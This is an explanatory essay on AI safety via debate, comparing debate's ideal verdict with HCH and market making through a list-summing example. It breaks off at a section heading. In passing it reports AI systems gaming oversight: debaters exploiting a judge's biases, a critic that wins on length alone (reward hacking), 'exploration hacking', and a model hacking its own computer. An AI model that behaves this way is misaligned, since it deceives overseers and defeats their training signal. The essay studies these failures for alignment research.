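# The judge's verdict after ideal debate as a definition of the correct answer

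## The debate game and the standard of correctness it implies

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a person reads the argument and names a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to extend human judgment beyond what a person can do alone.

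Debate is meant to address scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot evaluate. A common way to train an AI system is to ask people which of its outputs they prefer. This works for a robot's backflip, which most people can recognize even if they cannot perform one, but it fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken, and somebody would then have to point out that mistake. Irving and his co-authors arrive at debate by following this series of criticisms to its end.

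A training method's alignment target is the standard the system would meet if training worked perfectly. For debate, this is a standard of correctness: the system would give the answers that the judge endorses after the best possible argument on both sides.

### The rules

The simplest version has two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, and one judge.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
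3. The debaters take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks one winner.
5. Each debater's only aim is to maximize its own chance of winning.

One of the paper's sample questions is "Should we interview Eve?", which comes with a résumé and links to her past work.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Because only one can win, Bob benefits from exposing Alice's lies. Irving and colleagues reject the alternative of rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the reward, and two systems that share a reward could settle on the same lie.

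Some of the debate game's rules differ from those of a courtroom or a school debating club. Debaters choose their own answers, so no debater has to defend a falsehood. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. A debater that switches to a better answer partway through the debate loses.

Paying people to judge every debate would be expensive, so a model that predicts human verdicts can judge most of the debates in training. After training, the system can skip the debate and give the user its answer from step 2. The user then relies on the system having learned to open with answers it could have defended.

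### Optimal play and the single line of argument

A debater plays optimally when no other choice of statements would improve its chances of winning against the best replies. When neither debater could do better by arguing differently, the game is at a Nash equilibrium. "Ideal debate" means debate played at this equilibrium, and the "ideal verdict" is the answer the judge endorses at the end.

Ideal debate only partly determines a unique verdict. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model the game mathematically and use a standard theorem that each player's expected payoff in a two-player zero-sum game is the same in every equilibrium. So for a given judge, given rules and two given answers, each side's expected payoff in ideal debate is fixed, but more than one answer can still be optimal. In their simplest model, the debaters reveal facts one at a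 time to a judge with limited patience. The judge's final belief can then depend on who speaks first, and every answer between the two resulting beliefs is optimal.

All the statements and replies the debaters could make form a branching tree. The full case for an answer is the whole tree, which is far too big to show anyone. A debate follows one path through it, and the proposal depends on that path being informative about the rest.

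Suppose, as an invented example, that Alice argues Eve deserves an interview. She can open with Eve's last project or with Eve's degree, and Bob has two possible replies to each. If Alice opens with the project, the judge sides with her whichever reply Bob gives. If she opens with the degree, one of Bob's replies defeats her and the other doesn't. A careless Alice might open with the degree and lose, though she had a winning case. A strong Alice opens with the project and wins. The judge reads only one of the four possible exchanges, but Alice's win is informative about the others, because a strong Bob would have used a winning reply to the project if he had one. The debaters search the possible exchanges for the judge, so the verdict is reliable only if they search well.

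Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous number of continuations, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which move is best, and a novice can count the score. One debate can likewise be evidence about a large number of possible arguments and replies. However, a person decides who won a debate and can be wrong, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner.

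### The standard as a formula

Let H stand for the judge, treated as a function that takes a question *q*, an answer *a* and a list of statements, and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". With no debate at all, the standard is simply H(*q*, *a*) = 1: the judge looks at the answer and accepts it. With one statement from Alice it becomes "there is a statement *x* that makes the judge accept". With a reply from Bob it becomes "there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge accepts". For *n* statements, with Alice speaking last, it reads:

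∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … ∃*x*ₙ₋₁ : H(*q*, *a*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) = 1

In words, the answer is correct if Alice can make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, with the judge accepting at the end. The order matters because Bob hears each of Alice's statements before he replies and can tailor his reply to it. Irving and his co-authors use formulas of this form, treating the answer as part of the question, to prove a theorem about how hard a question such a game can settle.

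Real judges do not always reach the same verdict on the same debate. If the judge accepts with some probability, "there is" becomes a maximum over Alice's choices, "for every" becomes a minimum over Bob's, and the formula gives a probability of acceptance instead of a yes or no.

The formula does not include whether *a* is true, so truth can affect the verdict only through H. The verdict can also depend on the number of statements, *n*, because the judge might accept an answer after four statements and reject it after the fifth, even though its truth has not changed. Irving and colleagues therefore want debates to converge. If each new statement still swings the judge's opinion at the end, the method is not working. Experimenters can measure convergence by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

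### What the proposal claims

The 2018 paper does not offer this formula as a definition of truth. Its central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as an empirical question for each setting. If this holds, the authors hope that at every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up that calls for experiments on human judges, is more explicit. It states as a hypothesis that optimal play results in true, useful answers. If "true" meant "endorsed after optimal play", the claim that the answers are true could not fail. But the paper describes a case where it would fail, in which a judge is so attached to a bias that the optimal debater wins by appealing to that bias. It also proposes that early experiments use questions with known answers, so that experimenters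 can compare the verdict with the truth.

Training rewards the debaters for winning, so the truth matters to them only through its effect on the judge. The ideal verdict is therefore the alignment target whether or not it matches the truth, and the central claim is a conjecture that it does.

### The judge's instruction

H is a person following an instruction, and the wording of the instruction changes the standard. The 2018 paper suggests this one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Suppose Alice says that Eve has a degree in statistics, which is true but not very helpful, and Bob says that Eve would be the strongest candidate on the list, which would be very helpful and is probably right. A judge who cares most about truth picks Alice, while one who gives more weight to usefulness may pick Bob. The instruction doesn't specify how much weight to give each, so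 each judge has to decide.

According to the paper, the judge should also reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. The judge should punish misleading behavior that the opponent has exposed, even when this leaves the original question unanswered. In that case the debater who behaved better wins, even if the other gave the better answer. A judge told only to name the more likely answer might rule the other way, because catching Alice in one false statement does not show that her conclusion is false.

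Later versions of the game word the judge's question differently. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report on debates between people that OpenAI ran in 2019. Under their rules, a debater raises an objection to a claim, and the judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. If the debaters dispute the objection, a new round begins about it. The judge votes only on the narrow point disputed in the last round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate on the original question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use a much simpler test. The judge, an AI model, decides whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

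The ideal verdict on a question therefore depends on the judge, the instruction and the length of the debate. The narrow test of correctness suits arithmetic but would serve someone seeking advice poorly, since correct advice can still be useless. A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee that everything in the debate was acceptable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) separates honesty about the claim under assessment from the safety of the whole interaction, since a debater can frame true evidence to lead the judge to the interpretation the debater wants.

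### Evidence, definition or training target

On one reading, the ideal verdict is evidence of the correct answer. The truth is independent of the judge, and the verdict is a more or less reliable sign of it. Kovařík and Carey build this reading into their mathematical model, which contains a function that measures how far an answer deviates from the truth about the world. The judge has no part in defining this function. They call the winning answer's deviation the "debate error", and a debate promotes truth if optimal play always brings this error to zero. The definition leaves open whether a particular debate promotes truth, and some debates do not.

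In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) also treat the judge's verdict as evidence of the correct answer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs defines honesty as giving correct answers, and it needs a separate premise that the judges' errors "with respect to reality" stay within bounds. It also leaves out questions that involve value judgments, for which "with respect to reality" would be hardest to explain.

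*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which each question has a fixed yes-or-no answer before anyone debates it, and proves that honest play is each debater's best strategy for a certain class of problems. In this model, the verdict is evidence about the answer to the large question. But each debate ends with a human ruling on one small sub-claim, and the model represents human judgment as an oracle, a box that returns an answer to any query. The proofs do not allow for the oracle to be mistaken, so human judgment is final on these sub-claims.

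The other reading defines the correct answer as the one the judge would endorse after ideal debate, so the ideal verdict cannot be mistaken. This is absurd for a sum of numbers, because replacing the judge does not change the total. It is less absurd for questions about what a person ought to want, where it is unclear what the judge could be failing to detect. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* comes closest to this reading. It suggests that one could define alignment by the answer people would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think, a condition it calls reflective equilibrium. That definition rests on idealized judgment rather than on debate. The paper presents debate as an attempt to approximate the idealized answer, and the attempt could fail.

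A more modest position is that the verdict is only a practical training target. A developer needs some signal to train on, and this one may be better than the alternatives. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that came with the paper, describes the method as a way to get a training signal for complex goals. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says that the objective good, if there is one, is "not yet available as a target for AI training". Someone who holds this position can stay neutral about what truth or goodness is, but they still have to explain when the target is good enough, and that requires a standard other than the target. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, relies on such a standard when it says that misalignment would be ruled out if overseers knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always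 *correctly* endorsed them, since endorsement alone would not be enough.

The three positions differ on cases where ideal debate convinces a judge of something that looks false. If the verdict is evidence of the correct answer, the evidence was misleading. If the verdict defines the correct answer, there was no error. If the verdict is a training target, the target was imperfect in that case, and how much this matters depends on how often it happens and how much harm it does.

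### The ideal verdict and the trained system

A real system trained by debate may not give the answer that this standard defines as correct. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates two questions. The first is whether honest, helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win in the limit, which he calls "a very open question"; complex arguments, for instance, may be harder to defend even when they are true. The second is whether the trained model will do what the game was meant to encourage, which it may not, even if honest advice is the winning strategy.

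OpenAI conceded at the start that nothing guarantees optimal play, and debaters could fall short of it in several ways. Two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practice it, and then lose once an opponent lies. Buhl and colleagues worry about "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying strategies that would win, so that training never reinforces them. They say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

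The experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether training has fallen short of ideal debate or whether ideal debate itself leads to the wrong verdict. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker judge that stayed fixed during training. When the critic was limited to at most 150 words, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 75%, against 73% with no critic and 77% when training used the known answers directly. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favored length. One could say that training had failed to reach ideal debate, since a better solver might have learned to fight back. One could also say that it was getting closer, because writing at length is a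 good strategy against a judge that favors length. Adding the word limit changed the game, and therefore the ideal verdict, without changing the judge.

### Six questions

Whether the ideal verdict is well defined, and whether it matches the truth, depends on the kind of question. Six cases separate the possibilities.

The sum of a long list of numbers doesn't depend on any judge. This example tests whether a judge who can check only tiny steps will endorse the right total, and whether other definitions based on idealized judgment agree. When the task is to read a handwritten digit from six pixels, the answer is still independent of the judge, but the judge makes systematic errors that a debater can exploit. When the task is to choose a holiday, the right answer depends partly on the judge's own values, and the case for treating the verdict as a definition is strongest.

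Scientific claims that the judge already doubts or believes test whether argument moves people toward the truth or only toward whatever persuades them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides direct evidence from debates over ten scientific and technological discoveries, held before human and AI judges. An argument with a flaw that neither debater can find tests the word "ideal", since debaters with unlimited computing power would find the flaw and real ones would not. The last case is a proof in concepts the judge does not have. The debaters may understand the answer, but it is unclear whether the judge's endorsement of it means anything.

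## Adding up a long list: the answer under debate, HCH and market making

The numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 add up to 31. Suppose that in each step, the judge can only read one number on the list or check one addition of two numbers. A reader can follow every step for eight numbers, but the procedures below work the same way for a million. Because we know the right answer, we can compare it with the verdict after ideal debate and with the answers that two rival procedures, HCH and market making, would give.

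### Halving the list

Alice must state a total for the list and for each half, and the judge checks that the two halves add up to the whole. Bob then names the half whose total he disputes. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left. The judge looks up that number, and Alice wins if she stated it correctly; otherwise Bob wins.

Suppose Alice claims 33. The halves really add up to 9 and 22, but she cannot state both of those, because the judge would see that 9 + 22 is not 33. She has to misstate at least one. Here she puts the whole error in the second half:

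| Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 33 | 9 + 24 | 24 |
| 5, 9, 2, 6 | 24 | 14 + 10 | 10 |
| 2, 6 | 10 | 2 + 8 | 8 |

The judge looks up the last number on the list, finds a 6 where Alice said 8, and rules for Bob. Three challenges narrowed the dispute from a false total to one false number. Spreading the error across both halves, for instance by claiming 10 and 23, would not have saved Alice. Two true totals never add up to a false one, so whenever she splits a false total, Bob can challenge a false half. If Alice is honest, she states true totals at every step, and whatever Bob disputes turns out to be correct.

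Each challenge cuts the list in half, so a list of N numbers takes about log₂ N challenges, or about twenty for a million numbers. The judge checks twenty additions and looks up one number, instead of doing almost a million additions.

The judge needs Bob here because Bob knows which half is wrong (a strong assumption if debaters have limited computing power). A judge who heard only Alice could pick halves at random, but with eight numbers and one error, this would find the error one time in eight. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proves that a single system can sometimes convince a judge without an opponent. One condition for this is that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the underlying answers are wrong. A sum does not meet that condition, because a single wrong number changes it.

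In a particular debate, the judge can also reject a correct total. If Alice claims 31 but carelessly gives the halves as 10 and 21, Bob wins by disputing either one. This does not affect the ideal verdict, since an optimal Alice would have said 9 and 22.

Irving and colleagues count prime numbers in the same way. Alice states how many primes are below 2ⁿ and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob picks such a half. After n challenges they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of about a billion numbers takes thirty challenges. The method also works for a long simulation of a physical process. Alice states the final outcome and the situation at the midpoint, and Bob says which half of the run is wrong. The method fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice can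 choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely unlikely.

A newer protocol reduces the judge's work further. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have Alice write out the entire computation. For the list, that means seven additions. If Alice claims 33, she might write 2 + 6 = 10 among six correct additions. Bob then points to that line, and the judge checks only that one. The paper measures the judge's work by how many bits the judge has to read. For a computation with s elementary steps, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which step Bob is pointing to, two for the inputs of that step and one for its result. The paper also proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the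 question's length. The debate is longer, however, because Alice has to write down every step, even though the judge never reads most of them.

### The PSPACE theorem

Debate can in principle settle much harder questions than sums. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, with polynomially many statements, gives the correct answer.

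A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, so a polynomial-time judge works reasonably fast. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes counting exponentially large collections exactly, such as the primes below 2ⁿ, and deciding who wins a game like Go under perfect play, if the game has a limit on its number of turns.

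The proof takes only a few lines because it uses a standard result about PSPACE. One can write every problem in the class as a formula with the same alternating "there is" and "for every" as in ideal debate, with a fast procedure as H. This formula describes a game between two players, and if H is the judge, the player defending the truth has a winning strategy. Li and colleagues trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Chandra and others on alternating Turing machines, an abstract model of computation.

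The problems a judge can settle depend on the number of statements in the debate. With no statements, the judge can settle the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. With one statement from Alice, the judge can settle the problems in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Each further statement adds a level to this hierarchy, and reaching PSPACE requires the number of statements to grow with the length of the question.

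In the theorem, the judge is chosen to fit the problem. When a developer trains a system by debate, the judge is a person with existing habits of judgment, and the theorem does not guarantee that this person is the right judge for the problem.

The judge in the list example was also designed for its problem, and a small change to its procedure lets wrong answers win. Suppose the judge looks up the final number but never checks the additions. Alice can now claim that the total is 33, truthfully give the halves as 9 and 22, and defend true totals until the debate ends. Bob can't show that either half is false, so 33 survives ideal debate, as would 1,000. Ideal debate still gives a definite verdict with this judge, but the verdict no longer identifies the correct sum.

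Irving and colleagues state that their model assumes judges who are "limited but free of error" (the next case covers the errors of real judges) and debaters with unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, the ideal verdict on the list is excellent evidence of the total. But the proof compares the verdict with a total that arithmetic fixes independently. Someone who defined the correct answer as the verdict would have to accept that the list adds up to 33, and also to 1,000, for the judge who skips the additions.

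Addition is also an unusually favorable case for debate. A debate follows one line of evidence, while many real judgments require weighing several. Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice could summarize all the evidence and let Bob dispute any part of the summary, as he does with the list. They say this works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation like addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general.

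Any false number makes the whole sum false. This does no harm when the judge can check numbers exactly, but Li and colleagues are suspicious of arguments this sensitive to a single error when the steps depend on fuzzy human judgment. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support a claim and that the majority decides, one bad paper reverses the result. Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

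### The same list in HCH

Paul Christiano, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. In this arrangement, which Christiano calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", the ideal answer is whatever the Hugh at the top says. Christiano presents HCH as the best way he knows to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely.

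Suppose this Hugh, like the judge, can add only two numbers. Given the list, he asks one copy of himself for the total of the first four numbers and another for the total of the last four. Each of them asks two more copies to add a pair of numbers each. The four copies at the bottom report 4, 5, 14 and 8, the two in the middle report 9 and 22, and Hugh answers 31. Seven people have done one addition each. A list of a million numbers would need almost a million people.

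Nobody could run such a tree on a hard question, so HCH serves as the target of a training method called amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, by Hubinger, describes the method. A person answers questions with the help of a model, the developer trains the model to imitate the pair, and the cycle repeats. In the list example, the first model would learn to add two numbers by imitating a person working alone. The second would learn to add four numbers by imitating a person who consults the first, and the third would learn to add eight. Hubinger notes that the process reaches HCH only with a perfect predictor and unlimited data and training time.

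In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, compares amplification, in which a person hands out all the sub-tasks of a problem, with debate, in which two models criticize parts of each other's case. In the list example the two methods correspond closely, since the totals that an honest Alice would state are the reports of the seven people in the tree, and Bob's three challenges follow a path from the top of the tree to one number at the bottom.

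The definition of HCH refers to itself, which causes a problem that the list example doesn't show. Suppose Hugh passed the whole list on unchanged and repeated whatever the machine told him. An answer of 31 would fit the definition, since each copy would be repeating the copy below, but so would 33. When a commenter raised the possibility of several solutions, Christiano agreed that, even for a specified person, HCH is not uniquely defined unless the questions eventually come to an end. He added that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

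Limiting the number of consultations gives HCH a definite answer, but that answer can be wrong. Suppose someone asks the first person in a chain, "What is 100 + 100?" The first person rephrases this as "What is 2 × 100?" and asks a second, who changes it back to "What is 100 + 100?" and asks a third. The third has no consultations left and guesses 150. The second person passes this guess back to the first, who reports it as the answer. Longer chains can go wrong in the same way, because people keep exchanging the two questions and the last person still has to guess. Nobody notices the circle, because the people lower in the chain do not know what the people above them were asked.

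The seven people adding up the list avoid circular arguments because each question concerns a shorter list than the one before, and the same is true of the halving debate. A more open debate could still contain a circular argument, but the judge and both debaters see the whole line of argument, so Bob can point out the circle if it fits into the transcript. If the circle is too long, the hope is that the debate ends in a draw, or that Bob wins by saying early on that the question cannot be settled in the time available. Another suggestion is to deduct points from debaters each time they ask to examine a claim further, so that a debater who kept asking without ever reaching something the judge could check would lose.

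### The same list in market making

Hubinger proposed market making in 2020 as a relative of debate. It uses two models and a person:

1. The first model, M, predicts how the person will answer a question once the procedure is over.
2. The second model, Adv (for "adversary"), produces an argument meant to change M's prediction as much as possible.
3. M sees the argument and predicts again, and the two models repeat this until the prediction settles down.
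4. The person reads all of Adv's arguments and answers the question.

Training rewards M for predicting the person's final answer and rewards Adv for changing M's predictions. After training, the developer discards Adv and uses M to answer questions.

The name "market making" comes from a comparison with prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay a dollar if some statement is true. Suppose a share costs 50 cents, and a trader has an argument that would persuade everyone that the statement is 80% likely. She can buy at 50 cents, publish the argument, and hold shares worth 80 cents each. Traders can profit this way as long as someone has an argument that would move the price. A price that no argument could move already reflects all the arguments, including those nobody has made. Likewise, the ideal answer in market making is M's prediction when nothing Adv could output would change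 it.

Hubinger tentatively expected this to be close to the ideal verdict in debate, and perhaps better, because Adv can argue for any answer, while two debaters make the best case for only two. He accepted that a false argument might remain more convincing than every true one even after the person had seen all the replies.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that market making would need much longer transcripts than debate, and illustrated this with the addition problem. Suppose M predicts 33 for the list. To move the prediction to 31, Adv has to convince a person who can add only two numbers at a time, so it has to set out all seven additions. For a million numbers, it has to set out almost a million additions, whereas debate needs twenty challenges. Adv can't just state that the second half adds up to 22, because the person has no reason to believe it. In debate, the judge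 can believe such a claim if Bob doesn't dispute it, since Bob would gain by disputing a false one, but market making has nobody in Bob's position. In terms of complexity classes, Shah put market making at NP and debate at PSPACE.

Hubinger replied that Adv's arguments could cite M's own predictions. Suppose the person listens to only two kinds of argument:

- The total of a list with one number is that number.
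- The total of a longer list is *z*, because M predicts *x* for its first half and *y* for its second half, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

If M predicted anything but 6 for the list containing only 6, Adv could show the number and change the prediction. So once Adv can no longer gain anything, M is right about every one-number list. M must then also be right about every pair, because the person can check that 2 + 6 = 8 and Adv would expose any other prediction. The same reasoning applies to lists of four and then to the whole list, so M predicts 31 immediately and Adv has nothing to add. The transcript is shorter than in debate, and its length doesn't depend on the length of the list.

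Shah replied that this requires the person to trust M's predictions on questions the person cannot check, and that the citations can be circular. Adv could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing M's prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Adv could likewise defend 24 as the sum of the last four numbers in the list by citing M's predictions of 33 for the whole list and 9 for the first four, then defend 33 by citing M's predictions of 9 and 24 for the halves. Both calculations are correct, so a person who checked only the calculations would accept a false total.

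In the list example, Hubinger's two rules exclude this argument because they let Adv cite only predictions about shorter lists. He thought that a person could in theory find such rules for any question a computer can answer. Shah doubted that a person could do this in practice, though he found it plausible that some other argument would always break the circle. He granted that simple algorithmic problems have an obvious order from simple to complex, but said that in general it is not clear what the simpler case would be. His doubt seems justified. For example, it is hard to say which smaller questions someone would have to settle before deciding whether a novel is good, and the answers to some of them might depend on the verdict on the novel.

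Training is also difficult because M starts out unreliable. If Adv cites a wrong prediction and the person believes it, the person's answer trains M in the wrong direction. Errors are more likely in long chains. If each cited prediction had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 would contain at least one error about 63% of the time.

### Whether market making has a stable answer

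Shah also questioned whether market making has an ideal answer. A stable prediction exists only if there is some answer that no argument would move the person away from. He thought Adv could probably find something to say that would shift the person's view away from any answer, including the true one.

Suppose Adv tells the person that it picked two numbers from the list at random and got 9 and 6. They average 7.5, so eight such numbers should add up to about 60. In fact, Adv picked the two largest numbers. Adv earns a reward if the person moves even slightly away from 31, so it has a reason to make the argument. Hubinger answered that another argument could then bring the person back to 31, which would remove the reward in the long run. Shah pointed out that the correction also has to fit into the transcript, unless the person is willing to trust citations of M.

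He gave an example in which every argument is true. The person wants to know how many of a large number of coins show heads, but can look at only one coin at a time. The person's estimate is the number of heads seen so far plus half the number of coins not yet seen, so each coin Adv reveals moves the estimate up or down by one half. If Adv always revealed every coin, M could predict the true count from the start, and Adv would never earn anything. Adv does better by revealing some coins at random and sometimes revealing nothing, so that M cannot predict what the person will end up seeing. There is then no reason for M's prediction to settle on the true count.

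Hubinger replied that he wanted an Adv that takes M's behavior as given and doesn't consider how its own policy affects what M learned to predict. Such an Adv would not hold coins back. But ordinary training does not guarantee a model like this, and Hubinger said that getting one would take an additional constraint during training. In debate, which is zero-sum, the existence of an equilibrium does not depend on such a constraint. Market making is not zero-sum, because the goals of M and Adv are not opposed.

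Even where a stable answer exists, the person may take a very long time to reach it. One participant in the discussion imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about that question for more than three hundred years without settling it. A model trained on questions that people settle quickly might answer a question like this by predicting what the person would think after some arbitrary number of arguments.

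*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes earlier implementations of market making as mainly toy versions and reports full cycles of the method with language models. It also describes a somewhat different market, in which models trade on their own beliefs and the price approaches what they collectively believe. The ideal answer of that market would be the models' collective opinion about the list, whereas Hubinger's M is supposed to predict a person's opinion.

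### How hard a question each method could settle

Shah's comparison of NP with PSPACE was part of a wider attempt to rank training methods by the hardest problems they could solve in principle. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger assumes models of unlimited ability and a person who can solve any problem in P. A method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person can follow some strategy under which any optimal model gives the correct answer, whether or not the person can verify it.

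He soon had to correct his first list, on which a basic form of amplification reached only PSPACE. The corrected list appears in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), and these are its main entries:

| Class | Problems in the class | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making; amplification with weak HCH |
| NEXP | Solvable in exponential time with the help of a lucky guess | Debate with cross-examination |
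| R | Solvable by a computer in any finite time | Amplification with strong HCH; market making with pointers |

Each class contains the ones above it. In weak HCH, people exchange messages short enough to read in full. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers to texts of any length, and a person can pass on a pointer without reading the text. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what the opponent has said since, so the opponent cannot adapt its story to each new question.

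The table does not rank the methods by truthfulness. The proofs for HCH and market making give lower bounds, so a method might solve harder problems than its row shows. They also make the PSPACE theorem's main assumption, that the person follows a strategy written for the problem. For instance, in the proof that market making with pointers reaches R, the person ignores every argument outside a few prescribed forms. Hubinger's two rules for the list are a simple example of such a strategy.

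Some readers questioned whether we can learn much about people from the classes. One commenter argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so no one could build the optimal models in the proofs, and safety arguments about optimal models would not apply to real ones. Another thought it was still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, but did not take the assumption about people literally, because he could solve small instances of a problem that is hard in general and could not multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Adding up a list is also in P, so every method in the table can handle it in principle. The methods differ in how much of the list the person has to read and whose claims the person has to trust.

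### Whether anyone knows what ideal debate looks like

Also in 2020, Hubinger made a more basic objection to debate. He calls a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss (the penalty that training minimizes) is at least trying to do what we want. No real model will reach the optimum, but Hubinger argued that if the optimum is safe, harder training is less likely to turn a harmless objective into a harmful one.

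The optimum for amplification by imitation is HCH, which consists of people we can choose and instruct, and we can reason about how they would work together. With debate, we would have to predict how superhuman players would behave in a game where any string of words is a legal move and the aim is to convince a person. Hubinger thought this extremely difficult, and said that nobody really knows what perfect debate looks like. False claims might win because they offer fewer points to attack or make better rhetoric.

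One commenter objected to the definition by imagining a model that gives the best possible answers but begins each run by hacking the computer it runs on. If the loss depends only on the answers, this model is also optimal, so no such loss would meet the definition. Hubinger replied that he counted every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output. The definition requires only that the model *try* to do what we want, and Hubinger accepted that HCH would make honest mistakes. If the copy of Hugh who adds 2 and 6 is tired and reports 9, the tree answers 32, and HCH is wrong about the list but still aligned in Hubinger's sense.

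We also can't predict what HCH would answer just from knowing what it is made of. Someone asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could consult ten others. He guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but stressed that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The questioner pointed out that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree would contain more than a billion days of work, or about three million years, and the two could not agree even roughly on what it could do. Another commenter observed that human society is also made of people and often does things that no single sensible person would decide to do.

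A reply on behalf of debate can draw on Irving and colleagues, who discovered debate while trying to understand amplification better and describe the two as approximately equivalent. PSPACE is standardly described either as the problems solvable by adversarial games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or as the problems solvable by recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. If ideal debate always gave the same answer as HCH, anyone who knew what HCH was would also know what ideal debate was.

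For the list, the reply works as long as the judge checks every addition. Perfect play in this game is easy to work out. Alice states what the seven people would report, Bob cannot refute any of it, and both methods give 31.

The judge who never checks additions is a counterexample. Suppose this person adds correctly when asked to, but doesn't check a sum that somebody else has worked out. In HCH, the person is given 9 and 22 and answers 31. In debate, Alice says that 9 and 22 add up to 33, and the person accepts it. The same person gives two different ideal answers because HCH relies on the ability to work something out, while debate relies on the ability to notice someone else's mistake. The two descriptions of PSPACE imply only that both methods can solve the same problems if each has a suitable person, not that one particular person would reach the same answer in both.

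Debate and HCH can also differ when everybody is careful. Suppose the question is which number on the list is the largest. If Alice says 9, Bob has to name a larger number on the list or lose, so one reply settles the debate. A person in HCH who can compare only two numbers at a time needs a tree three levels deep. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate, which can work even when no person could think of the right sub-questions. The difference also weakens the equivalence, because people choose the questions in HCH, while in debate two systems choose arguments to win. Irving and colleagues call the equivalence "far from exact". To bring debate and amplification closer, they suggest training the questioner in amplification to expose the answerer's inconsistencies.

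Hubinger's objection therefore fails for debates in which the judge accepts only a few fixed forms of argument and checks them reliably. It still holds for open debate in ordinary language, the setting the proposal is meant for. Such debate allows arguments like the one that treats 9 and 6 as a random sample, and the answer then depends on how the judge reacts to them.

In a later comment, Irving describes debate and amplification as faster ways to evaluate one large computation. The full computation would follow every branch instead of letting the debaters choose one, which would take an exponentially large amount of work. For the list, it consists of the seven additions. He then divides the safety problem into two conditions, that the full computation would still be safe if slightly disturbed and that training by debate produces one of these slightly disturbed versions. He adds that if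 people are systematically biased, the first condition can fail regardless of the second.

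## Reading a digit from six pixels: the verdict of a judge with systematic errors

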